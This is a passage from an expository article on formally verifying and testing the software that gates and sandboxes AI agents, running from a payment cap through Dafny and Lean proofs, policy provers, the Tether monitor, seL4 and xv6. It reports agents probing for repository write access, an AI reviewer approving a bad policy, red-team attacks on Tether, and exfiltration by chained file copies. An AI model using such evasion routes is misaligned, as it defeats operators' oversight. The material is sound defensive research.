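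A tester can get the conditions from the program itself. Huang and Peleska use static analysis, which examines code without running it, when they need to learn a model of an unknown program. *Inferring Equivalence Classes from Legacy Undocumented Embedded Binaries for ISO 26262-Compliant Testing* (2026) works out the classes from the executable file, for software that must meet a road-vehicle safety standard. An analysis that treats integers as the machine does would separate the amounts that wrap around from those that don't.

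These methods require a single correct response to each input. Jan Tretmans's theory of input-output conformance, also from the 1990s, covers specifications that permit more than one. For example, a specification could let the gate either refuse an oversized payment or ask a person. An implementation conforms if it gives only permitted responses after every sequence of events that the specification describes, and silence counts as a response. Tretmans gave a procedure for generating tests and proved that a conforming implementation never fails any test the procedure can generate, while a non-conforming one fails at least one of them.

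The full set of such tests is usually infinite. Every correct program will pass a finite selection of them, but a faulty one may pass too. The theory assumes that the implementation behaves like some model of the right kind. If the implementation can respond to the same events in several ways, the tester also has to assume that enough repetitions will show every response.

All of these suites compare an implementation with a model, so the model has to be right. *A Novel Approach to HW/SW Integration Testing of Route-Based Interlocking System Controllers* (Peleska, Huang and Hübner, 2016) deals with railway interlocking systems, which keep trains off conflicting routes. It uses a design that engineers had already verified to generate the tests and expected results for the real controller.

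### Testing with unknowns

A tester with access to the code can use symbolic execution, one of the methods in Anthropic's comparison. The tool treats the total *T* and the amount *a* as unknowns, follows each path through the code, and records the conditions a run must meet to take that path. An SMT solver, a program that checks whether any values, such as numbers or strings, can make a logical formula true, then searches for values that send a run down that path and make it violate the specification.

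The payment gate has three paths, only one of which allows a payment. On that path, the tool checks whether any values with *T* between 0 and 1,000 and *a* above 0 give a 32-bit sum of at most 1,000 when the true sum is above 1,000. The flawed gate has such values, for example *T* = 1 and *a* = 2,147,483,647. For the repaired gate, which compares *a* with 1,000 − *T*, the solver finds that no such values exist. Three queries like this replace the 4.3 trillion tests.

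Symbolic execution amounts to a proof for a single request if the tool covers every path, the solver answers every query, and the tool's model of the machine is accurate. Loops are the main obstacle because they can make the number of paths unlimited, but symbolic execution can also be hard to apply to real code for other reasons. *Fuzzing for CPS Mutation Testing* (2023) compared it with a fuzzer for generating tests that kill mutants in software for physical equipment. Symbolic execution was applicable to only one complete program and part of another, and the fuzzer outperformed it on both, by about 47 and 11 percentage points.

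Bounded model checking unrolls each loop a fixed number of times and turns the result into a formula for a solver. Kani does this for Rust programs. An engineer writes a proof harness, a small function that looks like a unit test but calls the code with unknown values. With ten unknown amounts, one harness covers all 10³⁰ sessions of ten requests and many more, but not an eleventh request.

*HarnessLLM* (Wang, Liu and Huang, 2026) explains that a small bound on the number of rounds can miss real bugs, while a large one can exhaust the computer's memory before the check finishes. The tool can also check whether any run needs more rounds than the bound allows. If none does, the result holds for all runs. A session of requests has no maximum length, so the engineer has to check a single request starting from an arbitrary valid total and add the induction step. The result is then an unbounded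 proof.

Wang and colleagues used a language model to turn existing tests into harnesses. Their system replaces the constants in a test with unknowns, so a test of "900, then 101" would become a test of any total followed by any amount. From 494 tests in nine Rust libraries, it extracted 294 distinct ways of calling the code and produced a working harness for each in 145 seconds on average. The harnesses revealed six memory-safety bugs, five of which the developers have fixed.

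But the system also removes each test's expected result, because it looks only for memory errors and crashes. Kani reports arithmetic overflow, so such a harness would expose the wrapped sum in the flawed gate. The harness would still pass a gate with a limit of 1,001, which the original hand-written test catches. To prove that the gate enforces the payment cap, the engineer would have to write the cap into the harness.

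### What has to be known beforehand

Petrenko (2016), in *Fault Model-Based Testing from State-Oriented Models*, pairs Dijkstra's remark with a more modest question, whether testing can guarantee that no bugs of a predefined type remain. It can, under conditions that the W-method illustrates. Vaandrager and Melse use the term fault domain for the set of all programs that the implementation might be, given what the tester knows. A suite is complete for a fault domain if every program in the domain that passes the suite is correct. Adding programs to the domain can make a complete suite incomplete, but removing programs cannot.

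A test suite proves a program correct if and only if the tester has established, by other means, an assumption about the untested cases that rules out every faulty program that would pass the tests. Even testing every input requires the assumption that the program has no hidden state. More tests can make a weaker assumption sufficient, as when the W-method adds tests to allow for extra states in the implementation, but no finite number of tests removes the need for an assumption if the program runs indefinitely.

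One could object that establishing the assumption is itself a proof, so the engineer might as well prove the whole program correct. For small components, the assumption is often much easier. A compiler can check that a function uses only its arguments without any knowledge of payments, and the 4.3 trillion tests do the rest. That combination meets Anderson's size condition as the first volume of his study words it. Most of the control software around the gate offers no such shortcut:

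| Part of the control software | Assumption that would make tests conclusive | Can engineers establish it? |
|---|---|---|
| The payment gate's decision on one request | It depends only on the total and the amount | Yes, from the code or through the compiler |
| An approval process or stop switch with a few modes | The number of modes is known and there are no hidden counters | Often, if the code keeps the mode in a single variable |
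| The network proxy's list of destinations | The proxy treats all unlisted names alike | In part, because names vary in length and one machine can have several |
| A policy engine that accepts any policy | Longer policies behave like the short ones tested | Only up to a fixed size |
| Simultaneous requests | The gate finishes one request before it starts the next | Only by an argument about how the code locks its data |
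| The rule that every action passes through the gate | The tester knows every route to the outside | Not by testing |
| The kernel or hypervisor under the sandbox | The number of states is small and known | No |

A stop switch can belong in two rows of the table. It may have few enough modes for the W-method to show that "stop" always leads to "stopped". But whether every process the agent has started then ends depends on the kernel, and the same five or fifty test sessions prove very little about that.

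## How can the code that authorises an agent's actions be proved correct?

A finite set of tests proves the payment gate correct only if an engineer has already ruled out hidden state and unexpected classes of input. A proof about the code covers every input, so nobody has to guess how the code handles untested ones. But the engineer has to write the requirement precisely enough for a machine to check, and has to reason about a model that behaves as the program does.

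### Requirements a machine can check

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) calls a requirement boundary-enforceable if it refers only to the action the agent requests, the action's arguments, the effect the software produces and the state it keeps. Such a requirement can't depend on what a piece of text means. The payment cap qualifies because it needs only an amount and a running total.

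| Requirement | Can an engineer state it for proof? | What the statement refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Payments stay within 1,000 per session | Yes | the amount and the running total |
| The agent reads only files in its working folder | Yes | the file's path |
| The agent calls only approved tools | Yes | the tool's name and a list |
| The agent takes at most 50 steps | Yes | a counter |
| The agent does not share sensitive data | Only with definitions of "sensitive" and "share" | labels on files, and a rule for how labels spread |
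| The agent does not plant a flaw in code it may edit | No | what the edited code means |
| The agent does not deceive its user | No | what its sentences mean |

For the rule on sensitive data, a company could define "sensitive" as everything in the folder of customer records, and "share" as sending data to any machine outside a fixed list. These definitions are precise enough for an engineer to use. But the definition of "sensitive" leaves out a customer's name that someone typed into a chat, and it's unclear whether it covers a summary of a sensitive file. Someone has to decide what the definition should cover, and a proof can succeed even if that decision is bad.

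*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) estimates from recorded runs of coding agents that 28.2% of runs on one benchmark and 22.1% on another need somebody to judge content, for example whether an edit to a permitted file is malicious. No formal monitor can handle those runs.

### Guarantees for AI as a whole

Some researchers want formal guarantees for much more than the control software. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework with a world model (a mathematical description of how an AI's outputs affect the world), a safety specification, and a verifier. The verifier produces a certificate, which other people can check, that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. They argue that highly autonomous systems need quantitative assurance, and that testing a model on examples provides very little of it.

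Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof is about symbols, so a guarantee about the physical world is only as good as the model of that world. For threats such as engineered pathogens, no model is detailed enough, and nobody could measure the starting conditions well enough to use one.

The dispute is about whether adequate world models can be built. For a payment gate, the model only has to cover a sequence of requests and one number, so Dickson's objection has little force inside the software. It does apply where the software meets outside systems, because the proof has to assume, for example, that the bank pays exactly the amount in the request. Moon and Varshney address a more practical problem that Dalrymple's group identified, the amount of labour needed to write specifications and proofs.

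Proofs about the neural network itself would make the gate less important, but the results so far are narrow. Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved properties of networks with 300 simple units each, built for avoiding aircraft collisions. Later tools handle far larger networks, but these are mostly image classifiers, and the tools mostly check whether small changes to a given input can change the answer. For language models, the work that Moon and Varshney review gives probabilities. BEAVER computes sound bounds on how often a model's output will break a rule such as a required format, and C³LLM gives confidence intervals for the risk over a whole conversation. These figures hold for a stated distribution of inputs, so they may not hold for inputs an attacker chooses.

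### The payment gate, by induction

The first section argued informally that the gate never overspends. A machine-checked version has to be more careful about what the total is.

Let *T* be the total that the gate stores, and let *S* be the true sum of the payments it has allowed. *S* appears nowhere in the program. Engineers call it a ghost variable, because it exists only for the proof. The requirement is that *S* ≤ 1,000 after every request, but the gate compares *T* with the limit, so the proof needs a stronger statement that ties the two together:

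*T* = *S* and 0 ≤ *T* ≤ 1,000.

A statement that holds at the start, and that every request preserves, is an inductive invariant. At the start of a session *T* and *S* are both 0, so it holds. Now suppose it holds before a request for an amount *a*:

- If *a* ≤ 0, the gate refuses, and neither *T* nor *S* changes.
- If *a* > 0 and *T* + *a* > 1,000, the gate refuses, and again neither changes.
- If *a* > 0 and *T* + *a* ≤ 1,000, the gate pays. The new total is *T* + *a* and the new sum is *S* + *a*. These are equal because *T* and *S* were, and the result lies between 0 and 1,000.

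So the invariant holds after any number of requests, and *S* never exceeds 1,000. The proof assumes nothing about the agent's request except that the amount, *a*, is a whole number. It therefore also covers an agent that follows a planted instruction or searches at length for a weakness, because that agent still sends only amounts.

The same case analysis proves the other half of the specification. If a positive payment fits under the limit, the gate reaches the third case and allows it.

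A tool can do the case analysis. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the engineer writes the invariant next to the code, and Dafny turns each case into a question for an SMT solver. It asks for a violation. For the third case, that means values satisfying

0 ≤ *T* ≤ 1,000, *a* > 0, *T* + *a* ≤ 1,000 and *T* + *a* > 1,000.

The last two conditions contradict each other, so the solver reports that no such values exist, and Dafny accepts the case.

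Dafny's ordinary integers have no upper limit. If an engineer uses them to copy the flawed Java gate into Dafny line by line, the proof succeeds, because the lines are the same as in the correct gate. The proof is valid for the Dafny version, whose sums cannot overflow, but the Java program still lets an agent move billions.

To model the machine, the engineer replaces *T* + *a* in the gate's comparison with wrap(*T* + *a*), where

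wrap(*x*) = ((*x* + 2³¹) mod 2³²) − 2³¹.

The requirement still uses the true sum, which is unbounded. The solver now checks whether any values satisfy 0 ≤ *T* ≤ 1,000, 0 < *a* ≤ 2³¹ − 1, wrap(*T* + *a*) ≤ 1,000 and *T* + *a* > 1,000. This time it can find a counterexample, such as *T* = 1,000 and *a* = 2,147,483,000, for which the wrapped sum is −2,147,483,296.

Correct arithmetic isn't enough if the engineer proves the wrong property. If the engineer drops the ghost variable to save effort and asks Dafny to prove only that *T* ≤ 1,000, the flawed gate passes, even with 32-bit numbers, because it checks that each total is at most 1,000 before storing it. After the two-billion payment the stored total is negative, which satisfies the condition. The proof is valid, but it covers only the gate's own bookkeeping, not the money actually spent.

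Solvers also raise false alarms. Suppose the engineer checks the repaired gate, which compares *a* with 1,000 − *T*, but leaves 0 ≤ *T* out of the invariant. The solver can then report that the gate refuses a payment that fits, giving *T* = −2,147,483,000 and *a* = 1, where the subtraction wraps. A real session never reaches that state, since the total starts at zero and never falls. The engineer has to notice this and add the missing condition. For a larger program, finding an invariant strong enough that every step preserves it tends to be the hard part.

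### The model as an arbitrary source of actions

Moon and Varshney extend the argument from one gate to an agent framework. In their Dafny code, the AI model is a method with a return type and no body. The verifier can assume only that the method returns some value of type `Action`, so it has to show that the framework behaves correctly for every such value, regardless of the model's training or intelligence. Verification languages have long had a way to represent an arbitrary value like this, called havoc.

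They describe the framework as a machine with a starting state. When the machine is in state *s* and receives action *a*, it produces a boundary event *e*, which is an effect on the outside world such as reading a file, and moves to state *s′*. A refused action produces a "no effect" event. The safety requirement is a condition Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s′*) that must hold at every step. Because Π includes the event, it constrains the framework's effects on the outside world as well as its records. The careless proof about *T* did not constrain those effects.

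There are two such machines. The abstract machine, *M*, is a short description of safe behaviour, and the concrete machine, *I*, models the framework's actual operation. For the payment gate, *M* would keep the sum *S* as an unlimited integer and pay only when the payment fits, while *I* would keep the 32-bit total *T*. The proof needs a relation *R* that pairs states of the two machines, here *T* = *S* with both between 0 and 1,000, and a relation *Q* that pairs their events, here "the same payment, or none". *I* refines *M* if three conditions hold:

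1. **Start.** The two starting states are related by *R*.
2. **Step.** Take any related pair of states and any step of *I* on an action *a*. Then *M* can also take a step on *a*, with an event related by *Q*, and the two resulting states are again related by *R*.
3. **Safety.** For every pair of steps matched in this way, if *M*'s step satisfies its safety condition, then *I*'s step satisfies the concrete one.

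The theorem is that if *M* is safe for every possible sequence of actions, and *I* refines *M*, then *I* is safe at every step no matter what chooses the actions. For any run of *I*, the start condition ensures that both machines begin in related states. The step condition then lets us build a run of *M* one action at a time, with the same actions in the same order. Since every run of *M* is safe, this one is too, and the safety condition implies that the run of *I* is also safe. The proof uses the same induction as the gate's, with a pair of machines in place of *T* and *S*. Moon and Varshney checked the proof in Dafny.

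The flawed gate fails at the step condition. With 1,000 already spent, *I* pays 2,147,483,000 and *M* refuses, so *M* has no matching event.

A framework that refuses every action might still be proved correct. If the abstract model *M* may refuse any action at any time, it can match every refusal by the implementation *I*, so refinement holds even for software that does nothing. The abstract payment gate avoids this because it permits exactly one response to each request. Moon and Varshney's theorem covers only safety, so it doesn't guarantee that the agent can still do its work.

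### PocketFlow

Moon and Varshney worked with PocketFlow, a deliberately minimal agent framework that represents a workflow as a graph. Each node does one job and emits an action, and the action's label determines which node runs next. They verified the loop that moves from node to node, for an interface with four kinds of action. Their policy permits reads only under a chosen folder, tool calls only to listed tools, and further steps only until the loop reaches its limit. Dafny then compiled the verified code to Python. They believe this is the first deductive verification of an agent framework, and published it as a workshop paper.

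Language models wrote the specifications and proofs in a seven-phase pipeline that took a workflow as input and produced files for Dafny to check. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the code and Claude Opus 4.7 did the reasoning. The researchers ran the pipeline four times on two workflows, an agent that reads files and one that answers questions from retrieved documents. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and Dafny took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to check each path through a workflow. Dafny rejects bad proofs, so the main risk is a bad specification, because Dafny has nothing to compare it with.

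The pipeline has several defences against specifications that are true but empty. The model that writes the safety property sees a description of the interface and a template, and never the implementation. Otherwise it could simply describe whatever the code happens to do, and the code would be correct by definition. After that, each specification has to get through three checks:

- Dafny must be able to read it and check its types within thirty seconds.
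- The pipeline strips the invariant to almost nothing and deletes the steps of the proof. Verification must now fail. If it still succeeds, the proof never demanded anything.
- A language model inserts a plausible mistake into the proof file, and verification must fail again. This is mutation testing, applied to a proof.

Every path passed all three checks, but so did one kind of empty specification. The second workflow had effects that the template had no field for. In comparison runs, the researchers let the model see the implementation while it wrote the property. It identified the mismatch and left the template's field unused, which made the property empty. For example, suppose a payment specification limits the sum of a list called "payments", but the Dafny model of the gate never adds anything to the list. The sum is always zero, so the limit always holds and Dafny accepts the proof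 even though money leaves the account. When the model couldn't see the implementation, it used an existing field to represent the new effect, and the property still constrained the workflow.

Moon and Varshney conclude that the checks are necessary but not sufficient. They propose a further check that each field the policy mentions can become non-empty. Four runs are too few to show how common the problem is, and the researchers found it in a small example they had set up themselves.

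### Every effect through one interface

The theorem applies to a deployed agent only if everything the agent does to the outside world passes through the verified interface. Moon and Varshney call this assumption effect exclusivity. It is Anderson's condition that the system must always invoke the monitor. They list what falls outside the theorem: direct Python calls, access to files or the network that the agent has by default, simultaneous operations, and faults in the Python runtime, the kernel or the hardware. The proof also concerns the concrete machine *I*, which is a model of the running Python. They tested whether the two match by feeding the compiled program a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions.

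So proof leaves the same gap here as testing did. Code that the agent writes and runs itself need not pass through the verified loop, and only the sandbox can contain it. Moon and Varshney rank sandboxes at the weakest level of their safety methods, "empirical", because people audit them but don't prove them correct. In practice, the guarantee for an agent that runs its own code can be no stronger than that. Their table puts containment verification at the highest level, "universal", which is right for the modelled interface but too high for the deployed system.

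The width of the interface matters just as much. If the agent has four narrow actions, a proof that the framework emits only permitted events rules out a great deal. If one of the actions is "run this shell command", the proof rules out very little, because a shell command can do nearly anything. Moon and Varshney recommend narrow interfaces for this reason, but coding agents are useful largely because they have a shell, so following this advice would make them less useful.

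### Asking a solver about the policy

A verified gate applies whatever policy it receives, including a badly written one, so the policies need to be checked too. That check has to be automatic, because policies change far more often than the gate's code and the people who write them are rarely proof engineers.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) faced this problem first, with the policies its customers write to control who can access their data. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes et al., 2018) describes Zelkova, a tool that translates these policies into logical formulas and uses a solver to check whether one policy permits any request that another does not. Customers can use it to check whether a storage folder is open to the public. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) cites the proofs about AWS's rented servers,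 access permissions and storage as previous work for a similar tool at NVIDIA.

NVIDIA's OpenShell runs agents in sandboxes and checks their outbound requests against a policy. For web traffic, it can let an agent read from a service but not write to it. According to NVIDIA, OpenShell's policy prover uses formal logic to check whether the permissions in a policy, including those that connected service providers add, stay within the operator's boundaries.

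Suppose the company lets its agent read anything from the bank's server, but wants it to write only drafts of payments, which a person then approves. That is the boundary. Someone writes a policy for a particular task that allows reads, and also allows writes to any address under "/payments/". If *m* is the type of request and *x* the address, the two formulas are:

policy(*m*, *x*): *m* = read, or (*m* = write and *x* starts with "/payments/")

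boundary(*m*, *x*): *m* = read, or (*m* = write and *x* = "/payments/drafts")

The solver checks whether any *m* and *x* make the first formula true and the second false. One such pair is *m* = write and *x* = "/payments/send". This counterexample is a concrete request, so the person who wrote the policy can easily see what is wrong. After they narrow the rule to the drafts address, the solver finds no such request. The result covers addresses of every length because the solver works directly with the condition "starts with" instead of listing addresses.

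A formula this short hardly needs a solver, but real policies combine network rules, file paths, process settings and presets, and problems arise from how these interact. *Policy Prover*, a third-party guide to the tool, gives examples: a read-only file system with a writable folder mounted over part of it, a wildcard port range that makes a list of allowed destinations far too broad, and an approved program whose parent program is not approved. The prover encodes all of this for Z3, a widely used SMT solver, which checks whether any concrete values satisfy a dangerous property. Early versions mainly checked whether data could leave the sandbox and whether an agent could write where the policy seemed to allow only reading.

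The tool's answer covers only the permissions it models. An experimental version from 2026 didn't yet model rules that deny access, ranges of network addresses or restrictions on MCP tools, and it returned "unsupported" when a policy used them. This is safer than skipping those rules, because the tool would then report success on policies it had only partly checked.

Such checks matter more once an AI model approves changes to policies. Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* describes an NVIDIA experiment in which agents spent ten half-hour sessions and two two-hour sessions trying to get write access to a protected code repository. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one malformed proposal that included write access. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and the agents wrote nothing to the repository.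 The article doesn't identify which part of OpenShell caught the mistake, so the experiment is stronger evidence for having a deterministic check behind the reviewer than for the prover in particular.

### When the same command is safe once and dangerous later

OpenShell's check covers one action at a time, as does the formal analysis for Cedar, AWS's policy language. Sistla and colleagues show what this misses with three shell commands. An agent uploads a harmless report to an outside site, copies a confidential inventory over the report, then runs the same upload command again. A policy that evaluates each command separately has to allow both uploads or neither.

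A log of an agent's earlier actions helps to authorise its next action only up to a point. AWS's Dogwood checks rules against such a log, and a rule can catch an upload of a file that the agent copied from the inventory. If the agent makes two copies, using a temporary file in between, the company needs a second rule, and a chain of three copies needs a third. With *m* ways to copy a file, catching every chain of up to *k* copies takes *m* + *m*² + … + *m*ᵏ patterns. For four ways and up to three copies, that is 84 patterns, and none of them catches a chain of four copies.

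Tether keeps labels on files instead. Each label records the file's level of confidentiality, from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret, and whether its source is trusted. A copy keeps the original's label, however many times the file is copied. The agent's working memory also has a label, and when the agent reads a file, the memory takes on the higher of the two labels. One rule, that only files labelled Public may go to the outside site, allows the first upload in the example and blocks the second.

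The policy is written in Lean, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks every step of a proof. The monitor runs the same Lean definition that the proofs are about, which avoids the mismatch that let unlimited integers stand in for 32-bit ones. The policy in the experiments has 24 rules, and Sistla's team proved seven properties of it for every starting state and every finite sequence of actions. For example, under this policy Secret data never leaves the local machine or network, nobody can change protected system files (apart from listed exceptions), and the agent can't gain administrator rights after it has seen untrusted or sensitive data.

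Another of the seven properties is that Secret data never enters the agent's memory, provided that it holds none at the start. Only reading a file and receiving data from the network can raise the memory's label, and the policy denies both when the source is labelled Secret. If the memory and the source are each at most Sensitive, the memory takes the higher of the two labels, which is also at most Sensitive. By induction, no sequence of actions can raise it to Secret. A language model drafts such proofs and Lean checks them. If the property is false, the model searches for a sequence of actions that breaks it, and Lean confirms that the sequence does.

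### What Tether tests instead of proving

All of this concerns eleven abstract actions such as "copy" and "upload". A real agent types shell commands, and a single command can run a script that performs many actions. Tether therefore runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system, holds back its network requests, and records its system calls (the requests a program makes to the kernel). A component called Isolate uses that record to work out which abstract actions took place. If the policy allows them, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the network requests. Otherwise it discards both.

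To be safe, Isolate has to assume that when a script reads one file and then writes another, data went from the first to the second. But if Isolate misses some way of moving data, the label doesn't move with the data, and the Lean proofs apply to a sequence of actions that never happened. Linux has many ways to copy a file, and nobody has proved that Isolate recognises them all.

So Sistla and colleagues fuzz Isolate, which infers a script's actions. A generator produces a random plan of file operations, such as copying the inventory to a temporary file and then to the report. The monitor first checks this plan as a list of abstract actions. The fuzzer then turns each step into a randomly chosen real mechanism, such as a copy command, a chain of piped commands or a direct transfer inside the kernel, and runs the script. Isolate infers the actions, and the same monitor checks them. If the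 two decisions or the final labels differ, the fuzzer has found a bug. The abstract plan serves as the test oracle, which most fuzzing for logic bugs lacks. The fuzzer tests only the mechanisms that someone has put on its list.

They also set an AI model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, to attack the whole system on ten tasks, with up to 15 rounds each. Attacks succeeded 40% of the time against an early version. The successful attacks exposed gaps in the tracing, such as its handling of hard links, which give one file two names. After three iterations no attacks succeeded, counting only the kinds of action that they claim Tether handles.

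The main evaluation replayed recorded runs from the two benchmarks and compared Tether with Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a second language model reviews commands. Auto Mode ran on Claude Sonnet 5, once with its default rules and once with Tether's policy supplied as text.

| Monitor | Attacks blocked, of 344 | Harmless runs wrongly blocked, of 1,590 |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
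| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

Auto Mode missed attacks hidden inside scripts, because the command line doesn't show what a script will do. When given the policy, it wrongly blocked fewer harmless runs than Tether did, with 1.7% against 5.0% on LinuxArena, the larger benchmark. Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 involved changes to protected files that the task hadn't asked for, and 7 involved undeclared outside machines. The other 17 came from commands that search every file on the disk. When such a search opens a secret file, Isolate must treat the agent as having read it.

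The perfect score covers only runs in which every action happened in the foreground and was of a kind that Tether models. Another 36.3% of runs on the smaller benchmark and 71.5% on LinuxArena involve background processes or databases, which Tether can block or refer to a person but can't follow in detail. The paper doesn't make clear whether these percentages are of all runs or only of those outside the main evaluation. The team also refined the policy using benchmark runs, so the 344 attacks aren't a fresh sample. If they were, the 3/*p* rule would put the failure rate for similar attacks below about 0.9%, but that bound wouldn't apply to an attacker who has studied Tether, who would send different attacks.

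The seven theorems don't depend on any of these figures. They hold for every sequence of abstract actions, including sequences that no benchmark contains, as long as Isolate reports the actions faithfully. The trusted base therefore includes Isolate, along with the tracing layer, the network proxy, Lean and the sandbox host's kernel. Attacks on that kernel and escapes from the sandbox are outside the scope of the work.

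## Have the layers that isolate agents been verified?

The payment gate depends on the kernel underneath it, just as Tether does. The proof by induction relies on the assumption that only the gate changes the stored total *T*. Even if the gate's code is correct, an agent that exploits a flaw in the kernel could set *T* back to zero between two requests, or copy the bank's key out of another program's memory and pay directly.

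A kernel decides which parts of memory each program can reach, and it runs in a processor mode where no other software checks what it does. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) point out in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* that any bug in such code can therefore cause arbitrary damage. A hypervisor has the same power over the virtual machines it isolates.

### Isolation as a property

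Integrity, one of the two parts of isolation, means that an agent cannot change anything it has no permission to change. If *s* is the state of the machine before the agent takes a step and *s′* the state afterward, then *s′*(*x*) = *s*(*x*) for every memory location *x* that the agent may not write to. A tester can find a violation in a single run by filling the gate's memory with known values, letting the agent's program run, and checking whether any value has changed.

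Confidentiality is harder to test because, as with Schneider's information flow policies, a single run can't expose a leak. Suppose a program that handles customer records runs beside the agent, and both can query the kernel for the number of free memory pages. The program allocates a number of pages equal to the last digit of an account number. If 4,096 pages were free at the start, the agent sees 4,093 when the digit is 3 and 4,089 when it is 7, so it learns the digit without opening a forbidden file. A test in which the agent sees 4,093 would look normal.

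Noninterference is the requirement that rules out such leaks, and it compares two runs. Write *s* ≈ *t* if two states of the machine look the same to the agent, though the secrets in them may differ. The kernel satisfies noninterference if, for all states *s* and *t*,

*s* ≈ *t* implies *s′* ≈ *t′*,

where *s′* and *t′* are the states one step later. By induction, two runs that look the same to the agent at the start look the same to it forever.

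A tester can refute noninterference with two runs that differ only in the secret, but has to guess which secret matters and how another program might signal it. The number of free pages also varies for unrelated reasons, such as when an interrupt arrives, so it can differ between two runs even when nothing has leaked.

A refinement proof doesn't by itself establish noninterference. Suppose an abstract model allows the kernel to answer some request with either 0 or 1. An implementation that always answers with a secret bit refines this model, because the model allows both answers, but it leaks the bit. Noninterference therefore needs its own proof, using a definition that rules out such open choices wherever the agent could see the result.

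### seL4

seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that does only what programs outside it can't safely do for themselves. It manages memory, threads and messages, and leaves files, networks and device drivers to ordinary programs. A program may use something only if it holds a capability, an unforgeable token that grants a particular right. The kernel has six system calls and about 10,000 lines of code.

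The 2009 proof was a refinement proof like the one described for the payment gate, but much larger. An abstract specification of about 4,900 lines describes what each system call does. A second specification adds the data structures and algorithms, and the C code is the third layer. The team used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that each layer refines the one above it. The result covers every program that might run on the kernel, including malicious ones. It also implies that the kernel never crashes and that every system call returns, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

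Klein and colleagues describe the results that followed:

| Result | Year | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity and authority confinement | 2011 | programs cannot change data, or gain and pass on rights, without authorisation |
| Bound on running time | 2011 | a longest possible duration for every system call |
| Correctness of the binary | 2013 | the compiled kernel behaves as the C code does, so nobody has to trust the compiler or linker |
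| Noninterference | 2013 | a suitably configured kernel keeps information from flowing between separated programs |

The proof is of "intransitive" noninterference, which allows information to pass only along approved routes. A company could let data flow from the agent to the gate and from the gate to the bank, but never directly from the agent to the bank. The proof depended on seL4's decision to give each program its own share of the memory that the kernel uses on its behalf, so there is no common pool of free pages that programs could use to signal each other.

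Klein and colleagues still assume that the hand-written assembly code, boot code, cache management and hardware are all correct. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, reports that the first proof covered 7,500 of 8,700 lines of C, leaving out 1,200 lines of boot code and 600 lines of assembly. The proofs apply to a kernel running on one processor core and do not cover devices that write directly to memory.

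The noninterference theorem doesn't cover timing channels either. The relation ≈ compares what the agent can read in the modelled state, and that state doesn't include the time a request takes. If another program pushes the agent's data out of a cache, the agent can measure the delay and learn something about that program. The bound on running time doesn't help, because a system call can stay within its limit and still take longer when the secret is a 7.

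The proof took about 20 person-years, including about nine spent building tools and methods that later projects could reuse. Trustworthy Systems estimates that the whole project, including design and programming, took about 25 person-years. The first proof was 200,000 lines of Isabelle, and by 2014 the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines.

Before the proof about the C code began in earnest, student projects and an adaptation to another processor had exposed 16 defects in the code. The proof exposed another 144. Most were simple mistakes, such as typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but many could crash the kernel or open a security hole. The comparison is somewhat unfair to testing, because nobody had tested the C code systematically, but it still shows how many simple errors can remain in code that people are already using.

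### xv6

In 2026, two researchers at MIT verified a different sort of kernel, xv6, with the help of AI agents. xv6 is a small operating system written for teaching. It provides Unix-style files, processes, pipes and a command shell, runs on several cores at once, and can switch between tasks even in the middle of kernel code. Its designers did not plan for it to be verified, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) report in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* that they changed almost nothing except to fix bugs and remove some unsafe debugging features.

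The kernel's 6,657 lines of C and assembly compile to 8,725 machine instructions. The theorem describes how those instructions behave on a model of a RISC-V computer. This model combines the official description of the processor, written in a language called Sail, with the researchers' own model of memory, devices and power failures. Because the theorem is about the compiled instructions, compiler and linker errors can't invalidate it. It also covers the boot code and assembly that seL4's proofs assume to be correct.

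For software that isolates agents, the most relevant part is a proof about arbitrary programs. It starts with a processor in user mode (the restricted mode for ordinary programs), with any contents in its registers and in the program's memory, and considers every instruction the processor could fetch and every result of executing it. In each case, either the processor is still confined to the program's own memory, or control has passed to the kernel at a fixed entry point. By induction, no program can break the kernel's invariants, whoever or whatever wrote it. This is the same idea as Moon and Varshney's model without a body, applied to machine code. The researchers first assumed that the processor stays awake while a program runs, and the proof failed because RISC-V has an instruction that lets an ordinary program put the processor to sleep. This is harmless because the kernel's timer wakes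 it again.

xv6 also has a sandbox, which blocks six system calls, among them those for opening and deleting files. The theorem guarantees that a sandboxed program can't modify any file, except one that was already open when it started. But the program keeps access to the console, so it could print a fake command prompt and wait for the user to type something. After someone has used the sandbox, the theorem therefore allows any console output at all until the machine restarts.

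Kaashoek and Zeldovich prove only safety. They don't prove noninterference, so a sandboxed agent might still learn something about another program's data. They also don't prove that the system keeps making progress, so the theorem would hold even for a machine that hung before printing anything, but they did run the system and see output. Their model assumes that a core's writes to memory become visible to other cores in order, though perhaps late. The RISC-V standard allows more reordering than that, and the theorem doesn't cover chips that use this freedom.

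### Bugs in the kernel and in the model

The proof exposed 11 bugs in xv6, ten in the kernel and one in a search program. In one, the kernel counted the links to a file without checking for overflow. With enough links, the count wrapped around to a negative number, as the flawed payment gate's total does, and removing a link then crashed the kernel. In another, a processor core could keep running an earlier program's cached instructions after a new program had taken over the same memory.

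Some of these bugs would have been hard to find by running more of the usual tests. Developers had tested xv6 only on QEMU, which emulates a RISC-V machine. QEMU turns on a memory-management feature at startup that the RISC-V specification leaves off, and xv6 never turned it on itself. The kernel therefore worked on QEMU but would have failed on hardware that follows the specification.

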